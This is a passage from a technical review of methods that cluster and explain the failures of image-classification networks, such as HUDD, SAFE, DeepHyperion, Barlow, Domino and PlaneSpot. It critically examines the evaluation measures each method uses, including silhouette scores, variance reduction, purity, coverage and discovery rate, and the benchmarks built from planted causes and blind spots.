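Evidence such as a silhouette score or a plot in which a cluster's members look alike is the easiest to collect, but it only weakly supports a common cause because it comes from the same features the algorithm used to group the images.

Data with no separate groups can still get a good silhouette score. Suppose brightness is the only feature, and the failing images are spread evenly from 0 to 1. K-means with two clusters splits them at 0.5 into dark and bright images. An image with a brightness of 0.2 is on average 0.13 away from the other dark images and 0.55 away from the bright ones, so its silhouette score is 0.76. The average over all images is about 0.63. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the network has one problem with dark images and another with bright ones.

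In the paper that introduced SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues write that engineers have to use such internal scores when they don't know the true causes. To check SAFE's features, they looked at whether the images in a cluster were visually consistent. This is a sensible way to test whether a network trained on everyday photographs can describe eyes and heads, but it gives little evidence about why the images fail, because the features themselves measure appearance. Better evidence must come from information the clustering algorithm didn't use.

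### Checking clusters against simulator settings

HUDD clusters heatmaps without using the simulator's settings, so Fahmy and colleagues could check its clusters against those settings. For each cluster $C$ and simulator parameter $p$, they calculated the reduction in variance:

$$RR_C^p = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ in } C}{\text{variance of } p \text{ in all failing images}}$$

If the head angle has a variance of 400 among all failing images and 100 in one cluster, the reduction is 75%. A reduction of zero means the cluster is as varied as the full set of failing images. Fahmy and colleagues looked for clusters with a large reduction in at least one parameter, because they didn't know how many parameters a cause would involve.

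They also listed values at which they expected the networks to fail. For the gaze network, these include the boundaries between gaze directions, very wide eyes, heads turned as far as the simulator allows, and pupils that are hidden or in the middle of the eye. A cluster passed this stricter test if a parameter on the list had a reduction of at least 50% and its average in the cluster was close to one of the listed values. For example, a cluster with an average gaze angle of 110 degrees could pass because it is close to the boundary at 112.5 degrees.

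| Network | Clusters with a 50% reduction in some parameter | Clusters that also lie near an unsafe value |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 100% | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 57% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 100% | 15 of 17 |
| Points on a face | 96% | not tested |

The paper lists 16 gaze clusters elsewhere and doesn't explain why only 15 appear here. Fahmy and colleagues left the face-point network out of the stricter test because they couldn't name unsafe values in advance. Too many things, such as thick lips or an open mouth, affect where a point lies.

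A match with the unsafe values is much better evidence than a silhouette score, because the values come from knowledge of the task and a cluster could have failed to match any of them. When a cluster did not pass, the researchers looked at its images and found a shared trait anyway. Some clusters of the open-or-closed network contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, and two head-pose clusters contained faces with visible white teeth. Traits found this way are weaker evidence, because most groups of similar images have something in common if one looks for it. The teeth are more convincing evidence than the eyes because the researchers also checked the training images and found no visible teeth.

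### How a smaller variance can mislead

The stricter test defines "close" generously. Neighbouring gaze boundaries are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as close if it is within a quarter of that distance (11.25 degrees) of a boundary. Since every range has a boundary at both ends, half of all gaze angles qualify. Half of all values also qualify for each of the two head angles, whose unsafe values include the extremes, the class boundaries and even a head that faces straight ahead. If both head angles vary little within each cluster and their averages are equally likely to fall anywhere, a cluster has a 75% chance that at least one average is close to an unsafe value. About 13 of the 17 head-pose clusters would then pass by chance, compared with the 15 that did pass.

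A cluster can also show a large reduction in variance by chance, because only one of the eye simulator's 13 parameters has to show it. The calculation below estimates how often this would happen if clusters were random draws from the failing images, assuming that the parameters are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Images in the cluster | Chance that a given parameter's variance at least halves | Chance for at least one of 13 parameters |
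|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 98% |
| 15 | 6.5% | 58% |
| 36 | 0.6% | 8% |

The simulator draws many settings evenly from a range, which makes such chance results somewhat rarer than in the table. HUDD's clusters for the open-or-closed network have 36 images on average, and its gaze clusters have more than 300, so chance explains little of their results. Chance matters more for small clusters and for the face-point network, where the researchers tested 54 coordinates in clusters of about 22 images. Those coordinates are far from independent, since all the points move when the head does. A simple check would be to draw random groups of the same sizes from the failing images and count how many pass.

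Even without luck, small clusters score better on this measure. A cluster of one image has no variance, so it gets a reduction of 100% in every parameter. Attaoui and colleagues applied the same test to SAFE, and every one of its clusters for the open-or-closed network had a reduction of at least 90% in some parameter, compared with 29% of HUDD's. But SAFE split a similar number of failures into 26 clusters, while HUDD had 14, and they acknowledge that smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar images. SAFE also discards outliers as noise, while HUDD assigns every failure to a cluster. The comparison shows that SAFE's clusters are more uniform, but the network may not have 26 separate problems.

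A more basic objection is that images that look alike will share simulator settings whether or not those settings cause the failure. Checking whether clusters lie near unsafe values doesn't fully solve this problem. The unsafe values listed for the open-or-closed network include the eight boundaries between gaze directions, and in one run SAFE had clusters near four of them. Those boundaries can't be the cause, because the network doesn't classify gaze. Looking down may well confuse it, though, since all four boundaries lie on the lower half of the circle and eyes that look down have lowered lids.

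The formula also compares failing images only with other failing images, so it cannot detect a condition that all the failures share. For example, every head-pose test image shows the same unfamiliar face, which the researchers partly blame for the failures. If we numbered the faces and treated the number as a parameter, its variance would be zero both in the cluster and among all the failures, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

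### Comparing failures with successes

The opposite mistake is to blame a condition that is just as common among the images the network gets right. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 10,000 test images. The failures form one cluster, and the lamp is on the left in 90 of them. The table shows two test sets that fit this description.

| Test set | Lamp | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
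| A | on the left | 90 | 8,910 | 1.0% |
| A | elsewhere | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |
| B | on the left | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| B | elsewhere | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

An engineer who looks only at the cluster sees the same thing in both cases. In test set A, the lamp is on the left in 90% of all images, so its position has nothing to do with failure. In test set B, the network is about 74 times as likely to fail when the lamp is on the left. But it still gets more than 90% of the images with the lamp on the left right, so something else must contribute. The lamp might also play no part, if whoever made the images mostly put it on the left when the head was turned.

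#### Failure rates on a map of features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) calculates failure rates for different kinds of input, using features that people can name. For handwritten digits, three of the researchers looked at a sample of images and agreed that the digits differed in how bold, smooth, broken or tilted they were. They then looked for a formula that matched their ratings of each feature. The number of light pixels matched boldness well enough, with a correlation of 0.67. They found no formula that worked for smoothness, which they often disagreed on themselves, so they dropped it.

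Two features at a time form the axes of a grid called a feature map. The tool DeepHyperion starts with real images of the digit 5. It repeatedly picks an image from a random cell of the map, changes its curves slightly, runs the classifier and puts the new image in the cell that matches its features. Each cell keeps the image that the classifier got most clearly wrong or, if it got them all right, the one it came closest to getting wrong. The tool also records each cell's failure probability, which is the fraction of the images generated there that failed.

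A cell with few images can have a high failure probability by luck. The researchers therefore highlight a cell only if its probability is above 0.8 and the lower end of its Wilson confidence interval is above 0.65. For $n$ images with a failure rate of $\hat p$, the lower end is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A cell with nine failures in ten images has a lower end of 0.60 and doesn't qualify. With 18 failures in 20 images the failure rate is the same, but the lower end rises to 0.70, so the cell qualifies.

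The digit maps had several regions with a high failure probability. For example, thin 5s that lean to the left were very likely to fail. Such a region is a better candidate for a triggering condition than a cluster of thin, left-leaning failures, because the failure probability also takes into account the similar 5s that the classifier read correctly.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested a network that steers a simulated car. A map based on the number of turns in the road and the sharpest turn had no region with a high failure probability. Two maps that used the car's average position in the lane did have one, and the researchers suggest that features of behaviour may be more useful for describing failures. But the car fails when it leaves its lane, so saying that it tends to fail when it drives close to the edge almost restates the failure and doesn't explain why it drove there.

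The failure probabilities also describe images that the search generated, not digits that people write. The classifier gets 99.8% of ordinary test digits right, but DeepHyperion keeps difficult images and makes new ones from them, so a cell can fill up with near-copies of one failing digit. This raises the cell's failure probability, and it makes the confidence interval too narrow because the formula assumes independent images. To find out how risky thin, left-leaning digits are in practice, an engineer would have to collect ordinary examples and test those.

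#### Finding what the failures lack

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, compare failures and successes without first asking people to name the features. Their method, Barlow, takes its features from a second, "robust" network, which its developers trained on images altered to mislead it. The internal features of such networks are easier for people to recognise. Barlow works on one class at a time and proceeds in three steps:

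1. It measures each feature in all images of the class, including those that the tested network gets right.
2. It keeps the 20 features that reveal most about whether the network fails.
3. It trains a small decision tree on them, which splits the images into groups with high and low error rates.

An engineer then looks at pictures that show what each feature in the tree responds to. Singla and colleagues applied Barlow to a standard photograph classifier, which fails on 30.85% of purse images. One feature seems to respond to buckles. On purse images where this feature is weak, the error rate rises to 41.79%. These images account for 64% of the failures on purses, so the classifier fails on only about 21% of the other purse images. For baseballs, the classifier fails on 30% of the images in which a feature for the stitching is weak, and on about 0.5% of the rest.

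Either pattern would be hard to discover by looking only at a cluster of failures. An engineer who sees 50 misclassified purses will notice their colours, straps and backgrounds, but she may not notice that none of them has a buckle. A missing feature stands out only in comparison with images that have it, and Barlow can find it because its tree uses images with and without the feature.

Singla and colleagues stress that these features are correlated with failure and may not cause it. Purses without a buckle might also be softer, or more often partly hidden behind an arm. One could test whether the missing buckle causes the failures by editing buckles into or out of the pictures and running the classifier again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on the horse pictures. Barlow also picks the features with the strongest link to failure and reports error rates on the same images,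 so some of the differences may shrink on new images. The gap for the purses is far too large to result from this selection alone.

If a buckle does matter, there could still be two explanations. Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious features, such as food on a plate, from features that belong to the object but that the classifier weights too heavily, such as the buckle. They suggest more varied training images for some failures and hiding the overemphasised feature in the training images for others. A person has to decide which explanation applies, because the error rates look the same in both cases.

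Comparing failures with successes can also miss a cause, because it can only reveal conditions that vary within the images being compared. The unfamiliar face appears in every head-pose test image, including those the network got right, so Barlow couldn't link it to failure either. Making that link requires images of other faces.

### What people see in a cluster

Attaoui and colleagues tested how well people can spot what the images in a cluster have in common. They showed each of 19 PhD students three sets of failing images from SAFE's clusters, containing 5, 10 and 15 images. For each set, the students ticked statements describing what the images shared, such as "The eyes are looking middle centre", or chose "None of the above". An answer was correct if it matched the unsafe value the researchers had already assigned to the cluster.

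Of the 19 students, 17 were correct with five images, 16 with ten, and 14 with fifteen. These differences could be due to chance. If the decline is real, Attaoui and colleagues think it may be because larger sets are more tiring or more likely to include an image without the shared trait. The result supports the assumption that five images per cluster are enough to see what most of them have in common. Engineers may do worse in practice, though, because they have no list of statements to choose from and would have to think of the right one themselves.

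The study didn't test whether people can identify a cause. A student who correctly ticked "The face is straight forward" had found a common trait, but couldn't tell whether it contributed to the failures, because none of the sets showed images that the network got right. A useful follow-up would be to give people the same list with random groups of images that the network got right, and count how often they find a "common trait".

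Singla and colleagues had 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft use Barlow's trees to examine a classifier's failures on two classes each. Ten could describe the features in both cases, and the other four in one. Several judged that a feature was spurious, and one concluded that a feature the classifier used for seat belts was actually detecting hair. Most proposed collecting more data, but nobody retrained the classifier to see whether the proposals worked.

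People can also be confident about a feature and still disagree on what it is. In a larger study, Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 visualisations to workers on a crowdsourcing site. For more than 800, the workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. But for one feature they found easy to describe, five workers wrote "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". Engineers who disagreed this much about a visualisation might collect different training images for the same feature.

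### When two explanations group failures differently

Different kinds of explanation can also produce different clusters of the same failures. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compared clusters of heatmaps with the cells of feature maps, using 250 misread 5s and 250 positive film reviews that a network had classified as negative. Heatmaps are low-level explanations that score single pixels or words, while feature maps are high-level ones based on properties such as the boldness of a digit or the number of negative words in a review.

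To measure agreement, they took each cluster from one method and checked how the other method had divided its members. If $p_i$ is the share that falls into cluster $i$ of the other method, the cluster's impurity is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

A cluster has an impurity of 0 if the other method keeps all its members together, and 0.5 if it splits them in half. Similarity is 1 minus the average impurity. The researchers calculated it in both directions and kept the higher value.

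The average similarity was about 0.65. A typical cluster of 100 failures would give this value if the other method put 77 of them in one cluster and 23 in another. The similarity ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 depending on the features and the type of heatmap. The highest value came from a five-cell map that used only the tilt of the digits. With so few cells, many failures end up together whatever their causes, so that value probably overstates the agreement.

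Because the higher value is kept, the similarity would be 1 if one method had only divided the other's clusters into smaller ones. A value of 0.65 therefore means that neither grouping is a subdivision of the other. If each failure has one cause, at most one of the two groupings can have exactly one cluster per cause. Both might be wrong, or both might split the same causes in different ways. A trait shared by the members of a cluster in one grouping can be spread over several clusters in the other, so the choice of explanation partly determines which "common causes" an engineer will find.

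Zohdinasab and colleagues also asked software engineering researchers which explanations gave a plausible reason for individual failures. They collected 48 questionnaires, 29 about digits and 19 about reviews, each covering ten failures. Participants could choose a feature map, either of two kinds of heatmap, several of these, or none. They chose none in 28% of cases (37% for digits and 13% for reviews). Readers can easily see how a word such as "stupid" in a positive review might cause a failure, but a few highlighted pixels often mean little to them.

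No type of explanation was clearly best for digits. For one misread 5, 23 of the 29 participants chose a heatmap highlighting the pixels that closed the top of the digit into a loop and made it look like a 9, while five chose the feature map. For another, 17 found no explanation plausible. These answers measure what people find convincing, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. One could test the heatmap explanation by erasing the pixels that close the loop and checking whether the classifier then reads the 5 correctly.

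## Whether clusters recover causes that are known in advance

Researchers can test a clustering method more strictly by creating failures whose causes they choose. They then know which failures share a cause and can check whether the method groups them together. Attaoui and colleagues did this in their comparison of 99 pipelines, and machine-learning researchers have built similar tests by deliberately giving models blind spots.

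### Nine planted causes

A pipeline combines a way of describing images, a way of compressing the descriptions and a clustering algorithm. Attaoui and colleagues used four outside feature extractors trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each with and without fine-tuning on images from the task. They also used HUDD's heatmaps, heatmaps of the input pixels, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Combining these 11 ways of describing images with three compression options (PCA, UMAP or none) and three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN) gives 99 pipelines.

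The pipelines were tested on six networks. Three are the familiar ones for gaze direction, open or closed eyes, and head pose. The other three detect unaccompanied children in a car's rear seats, predict steering angles, and locate other cars on the road.

The researchers planted each cause by taking test images that the network handled correctly and altering them so that it failed. They made noisy, blurred and dark images for every network, as well as shrunken ones that imitate a camera with the wrong zoom. For the head-pose network, they also drew a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses on the face. For the rear-seat network, they added an everyday object absent from its training images, such as a washing machine. These nine alterations gave 29 combinations of network and cause, with 1,990 altered images. Within a network, every cause had the same number of images, between 20 and 90, and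 the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary failures.

A strength of the design is that it alters only images the network had got right, so each failure would not have happened without the alteration. Noticing a trait in a cluster doesn't show that the failures depended on it in this way. The alteration may still be only part of the cause. The network might get a darkened face wrong partly because the head is also turned, but get an equally dark face right when it looks straight ahead.

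### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster $C$ is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause:

$$P_C = \max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|}$$

where $C_f$ is the set of images in the cluster with cause $f$. A cluster with 18 dark images and two blurred ones has a purity of 90%. Coverage is the share of planted causes that have at least one cluster of their own, meaning a cluster in which at least 90% of the images have that cause. The cluster with 18 dark images covers darkness, but one with 17 dark images and three blurred ones does not. Attaoui and colleagues ignored clusters without any altered images, on the assumption that these reflect problems the network already had.

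Even random clusters have some purity. The gaze images form five equal groups (four planted causes and the ordinary failures), so a large random cluster would have a purity of slightly over 20%. The purity would be slightly over 11% for the head-pose images, which form nine groups.

Pipelines that used the unmodified outside extractors did best, with a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for those that used heatmaps or autoencoders. The paper's appendix suggests a wider gap, since the 27 heatmap and autoencoder pipelines listed there have a median of only about 52%. Heatmaps have trouble with causes that affect the whole image, and most of the planted causes do. The autoencoders learned from ordinary training images, so they may have discarded whatever was unusual about the altered ones.

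Fine-tuning made the clusters much worse. The researchers retrained the later layers of each extractor on the network's own test images, without any of the planted alterations. This apparently made the extractors more sensitive to gaze direction and head pose but less sensitive to blur. With k-means, the fine-tuned pipelines had a median purity of 27%. Fine-tuned VGG-16 with k-means reached 26% for gaze and 16% for head pose, not much better than random clusters. Leaving altered images out of the fine-tuning was realistic, because an engineer looking for unknown causes couldn't include them.

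The best results came from unmodified extractors with UMAP and DBSCAN. With VGG-16, this combination had an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%. It missed one of the 29 causes, in the rear-seat network. ResNet-50 gave slightly purer clusters (94.9%) but lower coverage (93.3%), and Inception-V3 covered every cause with a purity of 90.7%. UMAP seems to matter most for coverage. Among the unmodified extractors, pipelines with UMAP covered a median of 85% of the causes, compared with 55% for those with PCA or no compression.

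### Perfect scores from split causes

A method can get perfect scores for purity and coverage without finding the right groups. Suppose it receives 80 dark images and divides them into 40 pairs. Every pair contains only dark images, so purity is 100%. At least one cluster captures darkness, so coverage is also 100%. Yet an engineer who treated each cluster as a separate cause would count 40 causes instead of one.

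Averaging purity over clusters, whatever their size, makes this worse. Take the 400 gaze images, 80 in each of the five groups, and suppose a method produces these clusters:

| Clusters | Images in each | Purity of each |
|---|---|---|
| 39 pairs of dark images | 2 | 100% |
| 1 pair of blurred images | 2 | 100% |
| 1 pair of noisy images | 2 | 100% |
| 1 pair of shrunken images | 2 | 100% |
| 1 cluster with everything else | 316 | 24.7% |

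The average purity is (42 + 0.247) / 43 = 98%, and coverage is 100% because each cause has at least one pure pair. But 79% of the images are in one mixed cluster. Neither measure includes images that DBSCAN discards as noise, so a method could also discard most of the difficult images and still score well.

Attaoui and colleagues therefore also report a redundancy ratio, the number of clusters divided by the number of causes they cover. A ratio of 1 would mean one cluster per cause. The ratio is 40 for the dark pairs and 43 / 4 = 10.75 for the clusters in the table.

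| Pipeline | Clusters | Causes covered | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, k-means | 19 | 17 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 97 | 25 of 29 | 3.88 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 of 29 | 5.55 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 174 | 28 of 29 | 6.21 |
| ResNet-50, HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 of 29 | 11.83 |

VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, the pipeline that the researchers recommend, made 174 clusters for 28 causes. Splitting was worst for head pose, with 77 clusters for eight causes. The K-means row lists far fewer clusters, but it conflicts with the paper's coverage results. It lists two clusters for the steering network, while the same pipeline reportedly covered all four of that network's causes, which would take at least four clusters.

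The researchers reply that redundant clusters take little effort to inspect. They assume that watching an animation of a pure cluster takes no longer than looking at a single image. On that assumption, inspecting 174 clusters instead of 1,990 images saves 91% of the work. They would rather have too many clusters than miss a hazard, and they suggest Xception as a compromise.

This is a good answer for a safety engineer who wants to see every dangerous situation, although she has to notice for herself that a cluster of dark faces turned left and a cluster of dark faces turned right have darkness in common. The researchers didn't measure how long that takes. The answer doesn't help someone who uses the number of clusters as a count of defects.

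### Rare causes

In the main experiment, all of a network's planted causes were equally common. Because real causes vary in frequency, Attaoui and colleagues also made ten new sets of failing images for each network, with a random number of images for each cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failing images in its set, the median share.

| Pipeline | Coverage of frequent causes | Coverage of infrequent causes |
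|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 71% |
| VGG-16, k-means | 86% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, k-means | 77% | 34% |

K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so it spreads the images of a small cause over larger clusters. DBSCAN can give a small cause its own cluster if that cause has enough images.

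A limit of 18% for infrequent causes is generous, because it includes even the nine head-pose groups when they were all the same size and each made up 11% of the images. The recommended pipeline still covered more than 90% of the causes that made up between 5% and 20% of the images, but no pipeline did well on causes that made up less than 5%.

It's hard to say how this applies to a larger test set, because the experiment changed a cause's share and its number of images together. A gaze set had at most about 640 images, so a cause below 5% had fewer than 32. Among the gaze network's 5,371 original failures, a cause with a 2% share would have 107 images. DBSCAN might find such a cause easily, because its minimum is a number of neighbours, not a percentage.

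### Causes that were already there

Planted causes may be easier or harder to find than the causes of a network's ordinary failures. Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on the ordinary failures of the three networks that classify simulated eyes and heads. They counted each unsafe simulator value, such as the gaze boundary at 67.5 degrees, as one cause and left out failures that matched none of these causes.

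The ranking changed considerably. The table gives averages for the three networks, with the purity for planted causes calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Pipeline | Purity, planted causes | Purity, existing causes | Coverage, existing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmaps, UMAP, DBSCAN | 66% | 92% | 91% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, k-means | 92% | 65% | 47% |

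HUDD's heatmaps gave the purest clusters of all 99 pipelines on the existing causes. (A summary table in the paper gives this pipeline a purity of 99% on the planted causes, which conflicts with the detailed results.) The heatmaps may have done well because many of the existing causes are borderline cases between two classes. A heatmap is computed from the class the network chose, so it probably contains information about which boundary is involved. VGG-16's features don't reflect the network's boundaries, but they easily distinguish dark images. Experiments that plant only darkness and blur will therefore tend to favour VGG-16, and experiments on borderline cases, heatmaps.

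The scores for existing causes are also less impressive than they look, because putting all of each network's failures into a single cluster would give an average purity of 55%. The purity would be 98.6% for the open-or-closed network, where 279 of the 283 failures had the same cause (an unrealistic pupil position), 50% for head pose and 16% for gaze. Several fine-tuned pipelines scored between 52% and 55%.

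Coverage is easier to achieve here too, because a cluster counted as covering its most common cause, even if that cause made up far less than 90% of the cluster. One fine-tuned pipeline covered 95% of the causes with an average purity of 55%. The recommended pipeline's 100% coverage is good, but it isn't comparable with the 96.7% for planted causes.

### A changed image is not a changed model

Attaoui and colleagues changed the images but not the networks. Their design shows that triggering conditions such as blur and darkness contribute to the failures, but the underlying defects are unknown. The networks may fail because their training sets lack blurred, noisy and dark images, though the researchers didn't test this by adding such images. If training on noisy images also corrected the failures on blurred ones, noise and blur would be two triggering conditions of one defect, and a method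 with perfect scores would have split that defect into two clusters.

VGG-16's features don't depend on the failing network, so one could blur or darken some photographs, cluster their VGG-16 features, and get much the same result without testing any network. The high scores show that UMAP and DBSCAN can separate visibly different kinds of image, but not whether they can separate different kinds of defect.

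A more direct test is to plant defects in a model. De Vita and colleagues did this with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates 24 kinds of real mistakes developers make when building and training a network. When they chose the right clusters, 9% of the inputs were enough to expose the defects every time, while a random selection of the same size had a 65% probability of exposing them.

Inferring defects from clusters, though, also requires different defects to appear in different clusters. If a poor learning rate and a missing layer both cause failures on sharp bends, a cluster of sharp bends doesn't show which is responsible, or that there are two. Humbatova and colleagues found that a planted defect can have many equally good repairs, so knowing which defect was planted doesn't give a single right answer.

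### Planting blind spots through the training data

Slice discovery is a closely related problem in machine learning. It aims to find slices, or groups of inputs that share an attribute, on which a model does unusually badly. Slice discovery methods usually examine the inputs that the model gets right as well as its failures. To test these methods, researchers often manipulate the training data so that the model does badly on particular slices, which makes the planted cause much closer to a defect.

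Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created weak slices in three ways:

- They made a subclass rare, so that it formed only 1% to 10% of the training examples of its class.
- They made the class go together with something irrelevant, as when most training pictures of birds also show sky.
- They gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

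They kept a trained model only if its accuracy was clearly lower on the planted slice. Since a trained model can have other weak slices that nobody planted, they also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random, so a method that reported a different slice was almost certainly wrong.

The method introduced in "Domino", which has the same name as the paper, describes images with CLIP and groups those that have similar features, the same correct class and the same predicted class. A setting determines how much the two classes count relative to the features. Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. It also chose the exact name of the slice from thousands of candidate phrases in 35% of the tests on photographs.

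These figures are far lower than the 96.7% coverage in the comparison of 99 pipelines, although the two studies use different measures. Eyuboglu and colleagues mainly used precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. A likely reason for the lower figures is that the slices are ordinary images of some subclass, which stand out less than heavily blurred images.

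The Domino experiments also confirm that features from outside the failing model can work better than its own. On photographs, CLIP's features raised average precision-at-10 by nearly 15 percentage points over the trained model's activations. The gap was much smaller for failures caused by misleading correlations. A model that relies on sky to detect birds has to represent sky somewhere, so its activations contain the cause. For these slices, simply sorting the images by correct and predicted class worked better than Domino's clustering. Most pictures of empty sky that the model misclassifies as birds fall into the same group, because the model makes the same mistake on all of them.

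### Several blind spots at once

Tests with one planted slice per model can't show whether a method keeps different causes apart. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, therefore trained models with up to three planted slices, or blind spots, each. In their test, SpotCheck, the model classifies artificial images of coloured shapes by whether they contain a square. They chose combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle, and gave every training image with that combination the wrong label. They then checked that the model was about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. Because they knew every feature of every image, they had a complete list of the blind spots.

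They count a group as belonging to a blind spot if at least 80% of its images come from it. They then combine all the groups that belong to the same blind spot. If $\Psi$ is the set of images in the blind spot and $G_1, \dots, G_n$ are its groups, its recall is

$$\frac{|(G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_n) \cap \Psi|}{|\Psi|}$$

The method finds a blind spot if recall is at least 80%. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots it finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its groups that belong to no blind spot.

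This is a better measure than coverage for the 43 clusters in the earlier example. The pairs of dark images contain 78 of the 80 dark images, so darkness counts as found. The single pair of blurred images contains only 2 of 80, so blur counts as missed, as do noise and scale. The discovery rate is 25%, while coverage was 100%. But because the measure combines groups, it doesn't penalize splitting a cause across many of them. Darkness would still count as found if its 80 images were split into forty pairs. Plumb and colleagues limited this by allowing each method only ten groups. Ten pairs would contain only a quarter of the dark images, so darkness would count as missed.

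They compared their own method, PlaneSpot, with three existing ones, including Barlow, the decision-tree method of Singla and colleagues. PlaneSpot compresses the model's activations to two dimensions and clusters them together with the model's confidence. They also repeated the test on photographs of everyday scenes, mislabelling, for example, all the zebras or all the elephants pictured with people. For these photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

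| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

On photographs, the best method found fewer than half of the blind spots, despite the easier thresholds. The researchers couldn't measure false discoveries there, because a model trained on photographs probably also has natural blind spots that nobody knows about.

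All four methods did worse when a model had more blind spots. Many of their failures came from merging two or more blind spots into one group, whereas splitting inflated the number of clusters in the comparison of 99 pipelines. An engineer therefore can't assume that a cluster count is always too high. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which fixing one blind spot made a model worse on another, so an engineer who sees only one of two merged blind spots could fix it and make the model worse on the other.

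SpotCheck comes close to testing for distinct defects. Each blind spot has its own batch of wrong labels, and correcting that batch should remove the blind spot. But each defect therefore has exactly one triggering condition, which may not be true in real networks. SpotCheck has no counterpart to a shortage of different faces, which might cause failures in all nine head poses. The planted blind spots are also unusually stark, since the model gets almost everything in them wrong. Plumb and colleagues say it's an open question whether blind spots made from wrong labels resemble natural ones.

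Wrong labels do not always create the intended blind spot. Of 90 models trained on photographs, only 65 learned all the blind spots they were supposed to. The models were less likely to learn narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, so the remaining tests contain more of the broad ones, which are easier to find.

### Do newer benchmarks agree?

As with the 99 pipelines, the ranking of slice discovery methods depends on the test. PlaneSpot came first in SpotCheck, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) ranks it last of four methods on 886 tests of the kind Eyuboglu and colleagues designed. The paper's own method comes first, usually followed by Domino and Spotlight. Developers often introduce a benchmark and a method together, and each of these three papers reports the best overall result for its own method. The comparisons may still be fair, but the method that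 wins on one benchmark may not win on an engineer's own network.

Some newer methods try to tie the groups more closely to how the model works. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups failures by how training examples influenced the model's predictions. This seems a promising way to look for defects in training data, since the same examples may have caused failures on two images that look different. Its evidence comes from the tests by Plumb and colleagues and by Eyuboglu and colleagues, so it has the same limits as those tests.

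*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) clusters the failures of concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether an image shows named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then choose a class from those estimates alone. For each failure, the method sets a concept to "present" and then to "absent" and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the failures by the model's estimates for them. It also favours groups in which the model makes the same mistakes about the same concepts. In tests on known biases, the method did better than earlier ones.

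An explanation of this kind refers to a step inside the model that an engineer can change and test. If correcting the estimate for "asymmetry" also corrects the diagnosis, the wrong estimate contributed to the failure. This test doesn't show why the estimate was wrong, which could be due to a lack of examples or bad labels. The second stage can also cause a failure by producing the wrong diagnosis from correct concepts. The method doesn't apply to an ordinary network like the gaze classifier, which has no list of concepts.

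Another approach is to use real failures and let experts define the groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind for systems that detect and outline objects. Experts can include causes that nobody would think of planting. But they group failures that seem to belong together, without the proof of a shared cause that a deliberate alteration provides.

### Checking natural failures without a list of causes

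In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary model to recognise objects in photographs, without planting any causes of failure. They took groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot and a random selection of failures. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza".

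The researchers then tested each description by searching for new images that matched it and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical images of the same object. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching images. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
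|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random failures | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random selection. The order of Domino and PlaneSpot is again the reverse of the one in SpotCheck.

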